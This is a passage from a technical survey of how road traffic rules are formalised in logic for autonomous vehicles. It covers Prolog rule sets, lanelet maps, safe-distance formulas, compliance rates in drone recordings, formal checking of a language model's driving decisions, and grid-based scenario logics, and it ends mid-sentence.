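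Other rules refer to mirrors or to a car's sideways position within a lane, and the model's traffic snapshot includes neither. Under rule 179, drivers who want to turn right should check their mirrors and position themselves just left of the middle of the road. Under rule 183, turning drivers should keep close to the left.

Work outside spatial logic covers many more rules. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and turned those that apply to autonomous cars into 313 rules in the programming language Prolog. A car reports its beliefs and intentions, such as a red light ahead and the intention to approach it, and receives a list of actions labelled "must" or "should". A query takes about a millisecond. The labels preserve the distinction that the two logics drop. This distinction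 mattered at a simulated junction, where a car that obeyed only the "must" actions turned right in front of oncoming traffic.

This breadth is possible because the Prolog rules contain no geometry or temporal operators. "The exit is clear" is a belief that the car supplies, just as *gap* is in the LTL formulas, and the manufacturer has to work out when it is true.

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) began with the junction section, rules 170 to 183, and modelled a subset of it. They wrote the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can translate into Prolog, and tested them in a simulation with two junctions. Simulated monitors watch the traffic and record possible violations. A second program then determines whether a violation is punishable or, as with an ambulance at a red light, excusable. The monitors report any vehicle that has a red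 light and is not stopped. Taken literally, this rule includes a car that is still braking as it approaches the line, unless the monitor watches only the road beyond the line.

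## The case for measured trajectories and detailed maps

According to Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), the hard part of formalising a traffic rule is getting a program to work out facts from measurements, such as whether there is a gap or whether a car has stopped. They therefore split the work into codification, which turns the legal sentence into a formula, and concretisation, which gives every proposition in the formula a definition that a program can evaluate.

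On this view, a rule is useful only if a program can check it against what a car or a camera records. The model should therefore be the recording and a map, and space should enter only through predicates. A program could compute reservations from speed and braking strength, but it could not compute claims, because human drivers do not announce which stretch of road they want next and a drone film of a motorway does not record it.

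In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues wrote in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that traffic rules are imprecise because courts have to decide cases with little evidence. They argued that precise rules become practical with autonomous vehicles, which record the scene around them. In 2015, Rizaldi and Althoff had argued in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* that a vehicle cannot be responsible for a collision if engineers can prove that it always satisfies the formalised rules.

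Maierhofer and colleagues begin with legal sources, including statutes, court decisions and a legal commentary. They restate each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers can check it before it is translated into logic. They then define the predicates and write the formula.

### Lanelets

The map consists of lanelets, which are drivable pieces of lane. Each lanelet has a left and a right boundary, and each boundary is a chain of straight lines between measured points. Like the nodes of the urban road network, lanelets form a graph, in which each one has predecessors, successors and neighbours. A program finds a whole lane by following predecessors and successors. The map also records each lanelet's type, such as main carriageway, shoulder or access ramp, and the markings along its edges.

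Mapmakers can make lanelets as short as they like, so they only have to cut a lanelet in two to close the second half of a lane for roadworks. Such a closure is awkward in the urban road network.

Each turn through a junction has its own lanelet, and the lanelets of crossing turns partly overlap. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff use this overlap to define a conflict area. One car is in another's conflict area if its body touches a lanelet on the other's route through the junction and it came from a different approach. An articulated lorry that swings out during a left turn is therefore in the conflict area of exactly those cars from other approaches whose lanelets it touches, and the map needs no special path for it.

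### In the same lane, in front, cutting in

A vehicle's state consists of its distance *s* along the centreline of its lane, its sideways offset *d* from that line, its speed, its acceleration and the direction in which it points. The first two predicates need only the map and the outlines of two cars:

- same_lane(a, b) is true if some lane contains both a lanelet that a's outline touches and a lanelet that b's outline touches;
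- in_front(a, b) is true if b's rear is further along the road than a's front.

Suppose lane 1 spans 0 to 3.5 metres across the road and lane 2 spans 3.5 to 7. A car 1.8 metres wide and centred at 2.7 metres extends from 1.8 to 3.6. It overlaps lane 2 by ten centimetres, so it counts as being in the same lane as every car in either lane. With measured trajectories, a car can occupy two lanes because its driver is careless or the measurement is off by ten centimetres, whereas in MLSL a car reserves two lanes because its controller has decided to change lanes.

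A third predicate, cut_in(b, a), is true if b touches more than one lane, shares a lane with a, and points towards a's side of the road. With these predicates, Maierhofer and colleagues formalise the duty to keep a safe distance. Its legal sources are § 4(1) of the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), the German road traffic regulations, and Article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. With shorter names, the MTL formula is

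G((same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front(ego, o) ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P ¬cut_in(o, ego))) → safe_distance(ego, o))

The monitor evaluates the formula for every other vehicle o within sensor range. O means "at least once in the past", here within the last three seconds, and P means "at the previous instant". The part after ¬O is true at the moment a cut-in begins. If a van starts to cut in at second 10, the ego car has until second 13 to restore its distance, after which the duty applies again.

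The exception depends on when the recording starts. If it starts one second after the van began to move over, the recording has no earlier instant at which cut_in was false, so on the usual reading of P the three seconds of grace never begin. The monitor then reports a violation by a driver who did nothing wrong. Noise can cause the opposite error. If the measured direction of the van flickers while it straddles the line, cut_in turns false and then true again, and the three seconds restart.

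### How far is a safe distance?

The predicate safe_distance compares the gap between two cars with a minimum that follows from the physics of braking. Suppose the car ahead drives at speed v_o and suddenly brakes as hard as it can, with a deceleration b_o. It stops after v_o²/(2b_o). The ego car drives at v_e and continues at that speed during a reaction time t_d, which takes it v_e·t_d further. It then brakes with deceleration b_e and needs another v_e²/(2b_e). It comes to rest behind the other car if the gap at the start is greater than

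d_safe = v_e·t_d + v_e²/(2b_e) − v_o²/(2b_o)

Maierhofer and colleagues set b_e to 10 metres per second squared, b_o to 10.5 and t_d to 0.3 seconds. The last column below shows the effect of a one-second reaction time.

| Ego car | Car ahead | d_safe, t_d = 0.3 s | d_safe, t_d = 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 11.1 m | 32.1 m |
| 35 m/s | 30 m/s | 28.9 m | 53.4 m |
| 30 m/s | 35 m/s | any gap | 16.7 m |

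It is not obvious that the formula is enough, since two cars could touch while both are still moving even though the ego car would have stopped further back. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (2016), settled this with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Assuming no reaction time, they distinguished three cases according to where the ego car would stop:

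1. If it would stop before the point where the other car's rear is now, there is no collision.
2. If it would stop at or beyond the point where the other car's rear comes to rest, there is a collision.
3. If it would stop in between, there is a collision exactly if the ego car brakes harder, is faster, would stop earlier, and starts with a gap of at most (v_e − v_o)²/(2(b_e − b_o)).

Suppose the ego car drives at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the car ahead drives at 20 and brakes at 4. The expression in the third case gives a minimum gap of 12.5 metres. If the gap is only 10 metres, the cars collide after 1.4 seconds, even though their braking distances of 56.25 and 50 metres differ by only 6.25 metres.

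Maierhofer and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the car ahead can always brake harder than the ego car. The gap may then grow at first, but once it starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the ego car stops. The gap is therefore smallest at the beginning or the end, and the short formula is enough.

The first of the three cases corresponds to the rule that reservations must not overlap. At 30 metres per second, with a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, a car's safety envelope extends 45 metres beyond its front bumper, and the rear of the car ahead must lie outside it. This distance would be right if the car ahead could stop instantly. The trajectory formula accounts for the room that car also needs to stop, which reduces the required distance to 11 metres but relies on an assumption about its brakes.

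### Stop lines, amber lights and priority

The intersection paper contains five rules. The one for stop signs, based on §§ 8(1) and 41(1) StVO and the entries for signs 206 and 294, becomes

G((pass_line(ego) ∧ stop_sign(ego) ∧ ¬lights(ego)) → O G[0,3](line_ahead(ego) ∧ standing(ego)))

By the time the ego car passes the stop line, it must have stood still for three seconds with the line in front of it. *Lights* is true if working traffic lights control the junction, *standing* if the car's speed is at most 0.1 metres per second, and *line_ahead* if the stop line is less than one metre in front of the car. *Pass_line* is true at the last instant before *line_ahead* becomes false.

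Unlike the British formalisations of a stop sign, this formula specifies where the car must stop and that it must stand still. It can still miss violations. With ten recorded instants per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between instants. It can jump from 1.2 metres before the line to 0.2 metres beyond it, so neither *line_ahead* nor *pass_line* is ever true and the monitor finds no violation. With 25 instants per second, the car moves only 0.56 metres at a time, so the monitor cannot miss it in this way. The operator O, which looks into the past, has no time limit, so a stop at one sign would also excuse a driver who ignores the next. Maierhofer and colleagues prevent this by assuming that each scenario contains only one intersection.

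The rule for traffic lights forbids a car to enter an intersection on red, or on amber if it can stop beforehand without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h, stopping this gently takes about 24 metres. However, the printed formula applies the amber ban only if stopping has remained possible at every instant since the light turned amber. Suppose the light changes when a car is 40 metres away, and the driver continues at 50 km/h. Once the car is closer than 24 metres, it can no longer stop gently, so the formula permits it to cross. Testing only whether the car could have stopped when the light turned amber would close this loophole.

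Priority comes from a table. Maierhofer and colleagues give each German priority sign a number for turning left, driving straight on and turning right. Here are four of the entries:

| Sign at the approach | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road (306) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| No sign | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Give way (205) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop (206) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predicate has_priority(a, b) is true if a's number is higher than b's. A car driving straight along the priority road has the number 5, so it goes before a car turning left from the same road (4) and a van at a stop sign (1). If the numbers are equal, the car coming from the right goes first. Unlike the priority points proposed for USL-TR, these numbers do not rise while a car waits.

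An ego car without priority may enter the intersection only if it does not endanger the car with priority. It endangers that car by forcing it to brake, which the monitor infers when the car with priority is at most 15 metres behind the ego car and decelerates by at least 1 metre per second squared. The ego car also endangers the car with priority if that car reaches the conflict area less than a second after it. When the car with priority goes first, the ego car must leave a gap of half a second before following.

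USL-TR's formula for a safe gap did not account for a fast car that had not yet reached the junction. The trajectory formula includes that car, but only because the recording continues long enough to show what happened. When a car is still waiting at the line, its computer has to predict the other car's movement over the next second before it can evaluate the rule.

### How often human drivers comply

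Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated their interstate rules on the recorded trajectories of more than 2,500 vehicles, each lasting several seconds. Most came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.8% |
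| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| Do not stop; do not turn round or reverse; form an emergency lane | 100% each |
| All of these | 36.6% |

Nobody in the recordings stopped, turned round or got into a traffic jam, so the three perfect scores show only that the formulas raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic. The researchers tested a further rule, about letting in vehicles from an access ramp, on an artificial scenario in which one vehicle broke it.

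The violation rates of the individual rules add up to about 65 per cent, and 63 per cent of the vehicles broke at least one rule, so fewer than 2 per cent broke more than one. Tailgaters and speeders were therefore almost entirely different drivers, perhaps because speeding requires an open road.

The figure for abrupt braking cannot come from the definition as printed. That definition counts braking as unnecessary if "the car decelerates" *implies* one of two conditions. The implication is true of any car that does not decelerate, so every car cruising at constant speed would break the rule. Replacing the implication with "and" makes the definition match the accompanying text.

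For intersections, the researchers used two junctions from inD, a similar set of drone recordings, and simulated traffic, with more than 2,000 road users in total. In the recordings, almost everybody respected priority and gave way to oncoming traffic when turning left. About 90 per cent obeyed the rule on stop signs, but this figure overstates compliance because most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign, and the formula is automatically true of them. If, for example, a fifth of the vehicles had passed one, half of those would have broken the rule. The offenders mostly rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line. In the simulated scenarios with traffic lights, about 18 per cent of vehicles broke the rule on red and amber, usually by stopping slightly too late.

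Esterle and colleagues avoided the problem of automatic compliance by also measuring violations as a share of the time when a rule's premise was true. They replayed merging traffic in Germany and China from the INTERACTION dataset. About one in four lane changes left too little distance to the car behind. Dividing by the whole duration of the recordings would have hidden this, because a lane change counts for a single instant. Drivers followed the car ahead too closely about 8 per cent of the time in Germany and 4 per cent in China. About 1 per cent of vehicles in the German recording and more than 2 per cent in the Chinese one failed to merge alternately where a lane ended.

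The 8 per cent reported by Esterle and colleagues is a share of time, whereas the 37 per cent reported by Maierhofer and colleagues is a share of vehicles, including any that were too close only for a moment, so the two figures do not contradict each other. The two groups also used different reaction times, one second and 0.3 seconds respectively. Esterle and colleagues found many more violations than Rizaldi's earlier evaluation, which they attributed to including a reaction time. The recordings also helped them to correct their predicates, since a formula that nearly every driver violates is probably wrong. A rate of 25 per cent is harder to interpret, because it could reflect bad driving or a formula that is too strict.

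### A verified monitor for overtaking

If the output of a monitor is to count as evidence, its code must not contain errors. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore built a monitor for § 5(4) StVO, on overtaking, inside Isabelle/HOL. They codified three sentences of the paragraph in LTL:

- G(begin_overtaking → sd_rear): a driver who moves out to overtake must not endanger anyone behind;
- G(merging ↔ safe_to_return): the driver must return to the right lane as soon as possible;
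- G(finish_overtaking → sd_rear): the driver must not obstruct the vehicle just overtaken.

The predicate *sd_rear* is true if the car keeps a safe distance to the vehicles behind it. To compute the other predicates, the monitor must first determine which lane the car is in. It treats the car as a rectangle and tests whether all four corners lie in one lanelet and whether any edge crosses a boundary. It returns a lane, a list of boundaries the car is touching, or "outside". The underlying test for whether two line segments intersect has been proved correct.

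The monitor then searches the sequence of answers for an overtaking manoeuvre. Suppose a car starts in lane 0, touches the boundary from instant 3, is wholly in lane 1 from instant 6, touches the boundary again from instant 21 and is back in lane 0 at instant 24. The predicate *begin_overtaking* is true from 3 to 5, *finish_overtaking* is true from 21 to 23, and *merging* is true at 21. Rizaldi and colleagues proved that if the search reports a move to the left, the car was in its original lane, then on the boundary, then in the next lane. Isabelle then generated executable Standard ML code from the verified definitions.

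The proof does not ensure that the definitions match the law. The search uses only the lanes of the ego car, so it wrongly includes drivers who move left and return without passing anybody, and it misses drivers who pass other vehicles but stay in the left lane. Esterle and colleagues point out that German courts treat passing alone as overtaking. The second formula is also very strict. If *safe_to_return* stays true once the gap is large enough, as its description suggests, the formula is false one instant after the car begins to merge. Esterle and colleagues relaxed the duty and prohibited only returning before there is a safe distance.

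Rizaldi's lanelets must also run steadily in one direction, so a single lanelet cannot contain a right-angled bend. This restriction hardly matters on a motorway, but a town map would need several coordinate systems.

### Breaking the least important rule first

When planning software uses such formulas to choose a trajectory, it sometimes finds none that satisfies all the rules. For example, a car cannot pass a broken-down vehicle without leaving its lane. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, rank the rules and look for the trajectory that violates the most important ones least. A lower-ranked rule matters only if two trajectories are equal on all the rules above it.

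Halder and colleagues measure violations by the robustness of an STL formula. Robustness records only the worst moment, so a car that leaves its lane by one metre and returns gets the same score as one that leaves by one metre and stays out. They therefore add the duration of the violation. A strict ranking also gives too much weight to tiny differences. If one trajectory scores 3.005 on the first rule and another scores 3.006, the first trajectory ranks higher even if it is far worse on the second rule. To avoid this, they sort violations into a few levels of severity.

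In the example of the broken-down vehicle, avoiding a collision (levels 0 to 1) comes first, then making progress (0 to 6), then staying in lane (0 to 3).

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes, does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes with the most progress, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
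| Stays in lane | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the obstacle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined cost is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane. The lane level is at most 3, so it can never outweigh one level of progress, and the progress and lane terms together stay below 32, the weight of one collision level. A computer can therefore minimise one number instead of solving a separate problem for each rule.

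Halder and colleagues tested this with twelve ranked rules on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of benchmark problems for motion planning. The safe-distance formula from Maierhofer's group was the fifth-ranked rule. Their planner took 0.38 seconds on average. Optimising one rule after another took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios, because each step had to preserve the exact results of all earlier ones. Where both methods succeeded, their solutions were almost equally good.

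In one scenario, the car was waiting to turn left at a busy intersection when an ambulance approached from behind. Making way for an ambulance ranked third and staying in lane ranked sixth, so the car moved out of its lane to the right, let the ambulance pass and returned. The printed rule, however, asks for a shift to the left. The car later braked hard for a driver who cut in.

The planner samples possible trajectories, so it may miss the best one. It also takes 0.38 seconds to produce a plan, which is longer than the 0.2 seconds between plan updates in the simulation. It has not yet been tested on a real vehicle.

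### Checking a language model before it drives

Large language models can choose driving manoeuvres from a description of the traffic, but they sometimes choose one that ends in a crash. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) formally checks the model's decision before the car acts on it. The language model returns a ranked list of up to three pairs of actions, such as "accelerate" and "move to the right lane". A program translates each pair into LTL. "Accelerate" becomes G(a > 0.2), where a is the acceleration, and "move to the right lane" becomes F G in_lane(right), which means the car eventually enters that lane and stays there.

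The program then adds the interstate paper's rules on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed. It computes the reachable set, which contains every state the car could reach while satisfying the formulas and avoiding the other vehicles. If the set becomes empty before the end of the planning period, no suitable trajectory exists, and the program tries the next pair. If every pair fails, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre, usually emergency braking.

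Since nobody can compute the exact set in general, Lin and colleagues use a slightly larger one. If the larger set is empty, so is the exact one, and the rejection is certainly correct. But a non-empty larger set does not prove that a suitable trajectory exists, so the guarantee depends on the fail-safe manoeuvre, which the system computes in parallel.

In a German street scene, the user told the car to "drive faster". The language model, GPT-4o, proposed three alternatives, in order: accelerating into the right lane, moving into that lane at constant speed, and slowing down in the current lane. The check rejected the first two because the car would have hit another vehicle. The third avoided a collision but failed once the check included the traffic rules. The car was already so close to the one ahead that it could restore a safe distance only by braking abruptly, which the rule on unnecessary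 braking forbade. The system fell back on an emergency stop.

Lin and colleagues also compared their system with DiLu, an earlier driving agent based on a language model, on a simulated motorway. Each of three traffic settings had 30 runs of 30 steps. These are the results for dense traffic on four lanes:

| System | Runs without collision | Steps without collision or rule violation | Distance in completed runs | Fail-safe steps |
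|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 m | none |
| SANDRA, likeliest behaviour of others, with rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SANDRA, all behaviour of others, without rules | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SANDRA, all behaviour of others, with rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

The second row shows that traffic rules do not prevent every collision if the system predicts only what other drivers will probably do. When the system considered everything they might do within the assumed limits, the remaining crashes disappeared. Adding the rules then made the car more law-abiding, but it covered less ground and used emergency braking in a quarter of all steps. This is partly because the simulator usually starts the car too close to the one ahead.

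The check took 0.03 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to answer. Testing all twelve possible pairs of actions without a language model was faster than waiting for GPT-4o.

### One car at a time

The motorway theorem for MLSL covers any number of cars, for as long as they drive. Formulas about trajectories give no comparable guarantee. Rizaldi's proof about safe distance covers only two cars in one lane, and a monitor checks only the traffic in its recording. In the motorway simulation, Lin and colleagues considered everything other drivers might do, but only for the next 1.6 seconds, after which the car relies on its fail-safe manoeuvre.

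The rules themselves do not guarantee safety either. Suppose cars A and B drive side by side in lanes 1 and 3 at the same legal speed, and both move into lane 2. They collide, yet both satisfy all nine of the interstate paper's rules. The safe-distance formula imposes no constraint because neither car is in front of the other, and neither car brakes, stops or drives faster than the other.

A planner can add a rule against collisions, as Halder and colleagues do, but it still has to predict where the other car will be. Their planner assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity. Before either car has begun to move sideways, A's planner predicts that B will stay in lane 3, and B's predicts that A will stay in lane 1. Lane 2 is empty in both predictions, so both cars start to move into it. They may detect each other and replan in time, but no theorem guarantees that they will. MLSL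 solves this mutual-exclusion problem with claims, which a model built only from recorded positions does not have.

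## The case for grids and relative positions

A test engineer preparing an autonomous car for a left turn across oncoming traffic wants to try every essentially different way the traffic can behave. Recorded trajectories cover only what other drivers happened to do. A snapshot with exact positions and speeds has infinitely many possible successors, so no program can list them all. The same problem arises when planning software compares many possible manoeuvres.

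Some researchers therefore make the model small enough for a program to search all of it. For two cars on 100 metres of a single lane, a model that divides the lane into 5-metre cells, each with room for one car, has 20 × 19 = 380 possible arrangements, while a model that records only which car is ahead has two.

### Ahead, level or behind

*Traffic Scenario Logic* (Wang, Xu and Ji, 2024) takes the second option. Its logic, TSL, describes a vehicle's sideways position by the set of lanes it touches, and its position along the road only in relation to other vehicles. Car A is ahead of car B if A's rear is beyond B's front, whether by two metres or two kilometres, and behind B if A's front has not reached B's rear. Otherwise A "covers" B, meaning that the two overlap along the road, usually in different lanes.

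A scene consists of the lanes of every vehicle and the relation between every pair, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes. The steps have no duration. A new scene begins when a lane or a relation changes, however long that takes. Here is a complete overtaking manoeuvre on a two-lane motorway, where lane 1 is on the left and B stays in lane 2:

| Scene | A's lanes | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|
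| 0 | 2 | behind |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | behind |
| 2 | 1 | behind |
| 3 | 1 | covers |
| 4 | 1 | ahead |
| 5 | 1 and 2 | ahead |
| 6 | 2 | ahead |

TSL has the temporal operators G and X, and its basic formulas include on(c, l), "car c is on lane l", and lonr(c₁, c₂, d), "the relation of c₁ to c₂ is d". The rule that two different vehicles must not be side by side in one lane becomes

G ¬(on(c₁, l) ∧ on(c₂, l) ∧ lonr(c₁, c₂, cover))

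Without coordinates, the geometry has to come from axioms, which Wang and colleagues call physics rules. One makes "ahead" transitive, which excludes the impossible queue of three cars. Others require a car's lane and its relations to other cars to change gradually, so it cannot jump from behind another car to ahead of it.

The published axioms for relations compare at most three vehicles at a time, so they permit some scenes that no real positions can produce. Suppose A is ahead of B in lane 1, C is ahead of D in lane 2, and each car overlaps both cars in the other lane lengthwise. If D overlaps A, D's front has reached A's rear and is therefore beyond B's front. C's rear is beyond D's front, so C must be ahead of B and cannot overlap it. A test library could therefore contain a scene that no simulator can set up. For a designer who wants to miss nothing, including an impossible scene is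 less harmful than omitting a possible one.

### Lanes that cross, join or overlap

In towns, TSL describes a car's progress in relation to points on the map as well as to other cars. There are three cases:

- Two lanes cross at a point without being connected. A car has yet to pass the point, is passing it, or has passed it.
- Lanes join at a connection point, where a car continues into one of the successor lanes.
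- Two lanes with opposite directions of travel share a stretch of road. The points at both ends mark where the overlap begins and ends.

One can read these points off a map in OpenDRIVE, the industry's standard format for detailed road maps. OpenDRIVE gives every permitted turn through a junction its own connecting road, much as a lanelet map does. In the T-junction example, six connecting roads link six single-lane roads. The TSL version has these twelve lanes, six connection points and three crossing points, but no measurements.

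A vehicle's length matters again when two crossing points are close together. A lorry may block both at once, while a small car fits between them. TSL generates both possibilities unless the user states how the vehicle's length compares with the distance between the points. The overlapping lanes model overtaking on a country road. If B is ahead of A and C is oncoming, TSL finds two scenarios: A waits for C to pass, or A overtakes before C arrives.

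Wang and colleagues prove that their model can represent any traffic scenario without pedestrians, but their rules exclude some of these. A car's progress past a point can never reverse, so the program never generates a driver who backs out of a junction. Only one vehicle at a time may occupy a crossing point, so the program generates no collisions there. An engineer can still test the car under development in the moments before such a collision, but would have to drop a physics rule to generate the collision itself.

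### Listing every scenario

Wang and colleagues encode the rules and the map as constraints for Telingo, a solver that lists all combinations of facts over time and discards those that violate a constraint. They chose this method over a list of permitted actions because it is hard to prove that such a list is complete.

Their first example starts with A behind B in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway and requires that B no longer be ahead at the end. There are four shortest solutions, each with three scenes. In two of them, A passes on the right because B has moved left. A user could forbid passing on the right with one more rule. If B is a bicycle that must stay in the right-hand lane, only one solution remains.

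All four end with the cars side by side, because the end condition rules out only B being ahead. In the ordinary version, A also leaves lane 2 at the moment it draws level with B. Representing a driver who leaves the lane before drawing level, as in the table above, requires a fourth scene. The list is complete only for the length the user has asked for, and it grows quickly as that length increases.

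For the unprotected left turn at the T-junction, the solver found 64 scenarios of nine scenes each. Fixing the vehicles' lengths relative to the distances between the points reduced these to 16. The two routes cross at a single point, so the cars can pass it in only two orders. The scenarios otherwise differ in how far each car has got when the other moves on.

The same solver can suggest manoeuvres. In one example, the ego car follows two cars that drive side by side and fill both lanes. If those two cars may do anything, there are 31 ways for the ego car to reach a scene with no car ahead of it. If they keep their lanes and relative positions, there are none. If the ego car predicts that the car on the left will pull ahead and move over to the right, there are three, which differ only in the timing of the lane changes.

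### Too fine and too coarse

Wang and colleagues used a grid in earlier work, which produced a vast number of nearly identical scenarios because a vehicle entering a cell a moment earlier or later counted as a new scenario. They object that grids and road segments both distinguish between stretches of empty road when the difference does not matter, and can fail to distinguish the positions of two vehicles within the same cell or segment. A grid may also miss events between two steps. If two cars face each other in neighbouring cells and swap places in one step, they have driven through each other, but they were never in the same cell.

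The complaint about segments applies only to the crossing segments of the urban road network, because cars have exact positions on its lane segments. The complaint about grids fits Xu and Li's grid of crossing lanes better and also applies to a logic that appeared two years after TSL.

### Names and moves on a grid

Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, defend the grid for motorway planning, which in their view is mostly a matter of choosing lanes and places relative to other vehicles. Exact coordinates can wait until a controller carries out the plan. In their logic, HSTL, every vehicle occupies one cell at each step. A formula is true or false at a particular cell, and its operators move this viewpoint without moving any vehicle:

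- Front φ is true if there is a cell in front and φ is true there. Back, Left and Right work in the same way.
- @ᵥ φ moves the viewpoint to the cell of vehicle v.
- ↓p φ gives the current cell the name p, so that the rest of the formula can refer to it later.

Names for vehicles already appear in MLSL, the logic of Hilscher and colleagues, but HSTL can also remember where a vehicle used to be. The formula for safe following needs this. With *ego* for the ego car, *lead* for the vehicle it follows, and N for "at the next step, if there is one", it reads

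@ego ¬Back true
∧ G(@lead ↓p N @lead (p ∨ Back p))
∧ G(@ego ↓q N @ego ((¬lead ∧ Back q) ∨ (q ∧ Front lead)))

The first line moves to the ego car's cell and requires that no cell lies behind it, so the ego car starts at the bottom of the grid.

The second line describes how the lead car moves. At every step, it stores the car's cell as p, goes one step forward in time and moves to the car's new cell. Either the new cell is p, because the car has stayed still, or p is directly behind the new cell, because the car has advanced by one.

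The third line does the same for the ego car and cell q. After the step, the ego car has either advanced into a cell that the lead car does not occupy, or stayed in q with the lead car directly in front. It may not dawdle. On a single lane with numbered cells, the ego car's movements follow from those of the lead car:

| Step | Lead car's cell | Ego car's cell | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | start |
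| 1 | 3 | 2 | cell 2 is empty |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | the lead car is directly in front |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | the lead car is leaving cell 3 |

The ego car enters cell 3 at step 3, the same step in which the lead car leaves it. The ego car reacts without delay, and "safe" means only that the two cars never share a cell after the start. But the safe-distance formula for measured trajectories includes a reaction time and the braking strength of both cars.

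### Half a million traces

Tulcan and colleagues wrote three model checkers for HSTL. Each generates traces, which are sequences of states up to a chosen length, and returns those that satisfy the formula. The baseline version tries everything. On a 3 by 3 grid, two vehicles can be in 9 × 9 = 81 states if nothing keeps them apart. The number of traces with up to three states is therefore

81 + 81² + 81³ = 538,083

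The second version starts by discarding every state that breaks a rule about single states. If two cars may never share a cell, 72 states remain, and these still form 378,504 traces.

The third version also uses assumptions about motion. Suppose each vehicle has two possible moves per step, such as staying put or advancing by one cell. Each state then has at most 2 × 2 = 4 successors instead of 81, and the number of traces is at most

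81 × (1 + 4 + 16) = 1,701

Excluding moves that would lead off the grid reduces it further. The reduction grows with the length of the trace because it applies at every step.

Tulcan and colleagues tested all three versions on an ordinary workstation and stopped each run after ten minutes. The times are in seconds:

| Test | Baseline | Rules about states | Assumptions about motion |
|---|---|---|---|
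| Following, lane of 9 cells | 14.7 | 11.9 | 0.686 |
| Crossing, 3 by 3 grid, 3 steps | 15.9 | 18.4 | 0.121 |
| Crossing, 4 by 4 grid, 4 steps | timeout | timeout | 25.0 |
| Overtaking, 3 steps | 11.1 | 1.58 | 0.266 |
| Overtaking, 5 steps | timeout | timeout | 48.2 |

In the smaller crossing test, the second version was slower than the baseline because its extra checks took more time than they saved. In a test where a car joins a platoon in the next lane, the third version took 1.75 seconds for a platoon of two and 101 seconds for a platoon of five. The time roughly quadrupled with each added car. The formulas for this test forbid the joining car from sharing a cell with a platoon car but allow platoon cars to share cells with each other, so the search also covers platoons in which two cars occupy the same place.

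Road hazards increase the number of states more than cars do, because a car is in exactly one cell while a hazard may be in any combination of cells. On a grid of four cells, a hazard multiplies the number of states by 2⁴ = 16. With two cars and up to three steps, all three versions had to examine 16,843,008 traces.

A planner in a moving car has to respond about ten times per second, so Tulcan and colleagues recommend their checkers for work done in advance, such as generating tests. The published algorithm needs one correction before use. To save time, it stores each intermediate result by step and part of the formula, but the result can also depend on the cell. For example, G @ego G ¬hazard requires that each cell the ego car enters stays clear from then on. Suppose the car moves from cell A, which is always clear, to cell B, which contains a hazard at step 1. The algorithm finds that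 A is clear at step 1, reuses this result for B and wrongly returns "true". A remark beside the algorithm includes the cell in the storage key, which would prevent this error.

### A map at three levels of detail

TSL and HSTL each fix one level of detail, whereas *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2021) leaves it adjustable. Its framework separates the static road network, with its signs and lights, from the moving traffic. The network is a directed graph whose edges are road segments, and each segment can be modelled as a length, a curve, or a curve with a width.

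At any of these levels, a designer can split a segment in two, for instance at the edge of roadworks, or rejoin the halves without changing any distance or route. However, reducing curves to lengths loses information. Suppose a 50-metre segment arrives at a point heading east and a 30-metre segment leaves it heading north. The curves cannot form one route because they meet at a sharp corner, but a model that keeps only their lengths would allow an 80-metre route that no car could follow smoothly.

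The curves also allow a check of the map, because the displacements around any closed loop must sum to zero. If a ring road consists of two equal semicircles and two parallel straights, and the map gives one straight as 100 metres and the other as 90, the ends of the loop are 10 metres apart. According to Bozga and Sifakis, simulators that assemble roads from OpenDRIVE components lack this check.

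The moving part of the model records each vehicle's position, planned route, speed, lane and waiting time. Rules for junctions have the form "if the map contains a junction of this shape, then the traffic there obeys this formula", so a rule can apply only to roundabouts.

Bozga and Sifakis formalise rules for roundabouts, traffic lights and junctions where every approach has a stop sign. At such a junction, if two cars arrive at the same time, the one on the right goes first. With shorter names, their formula is

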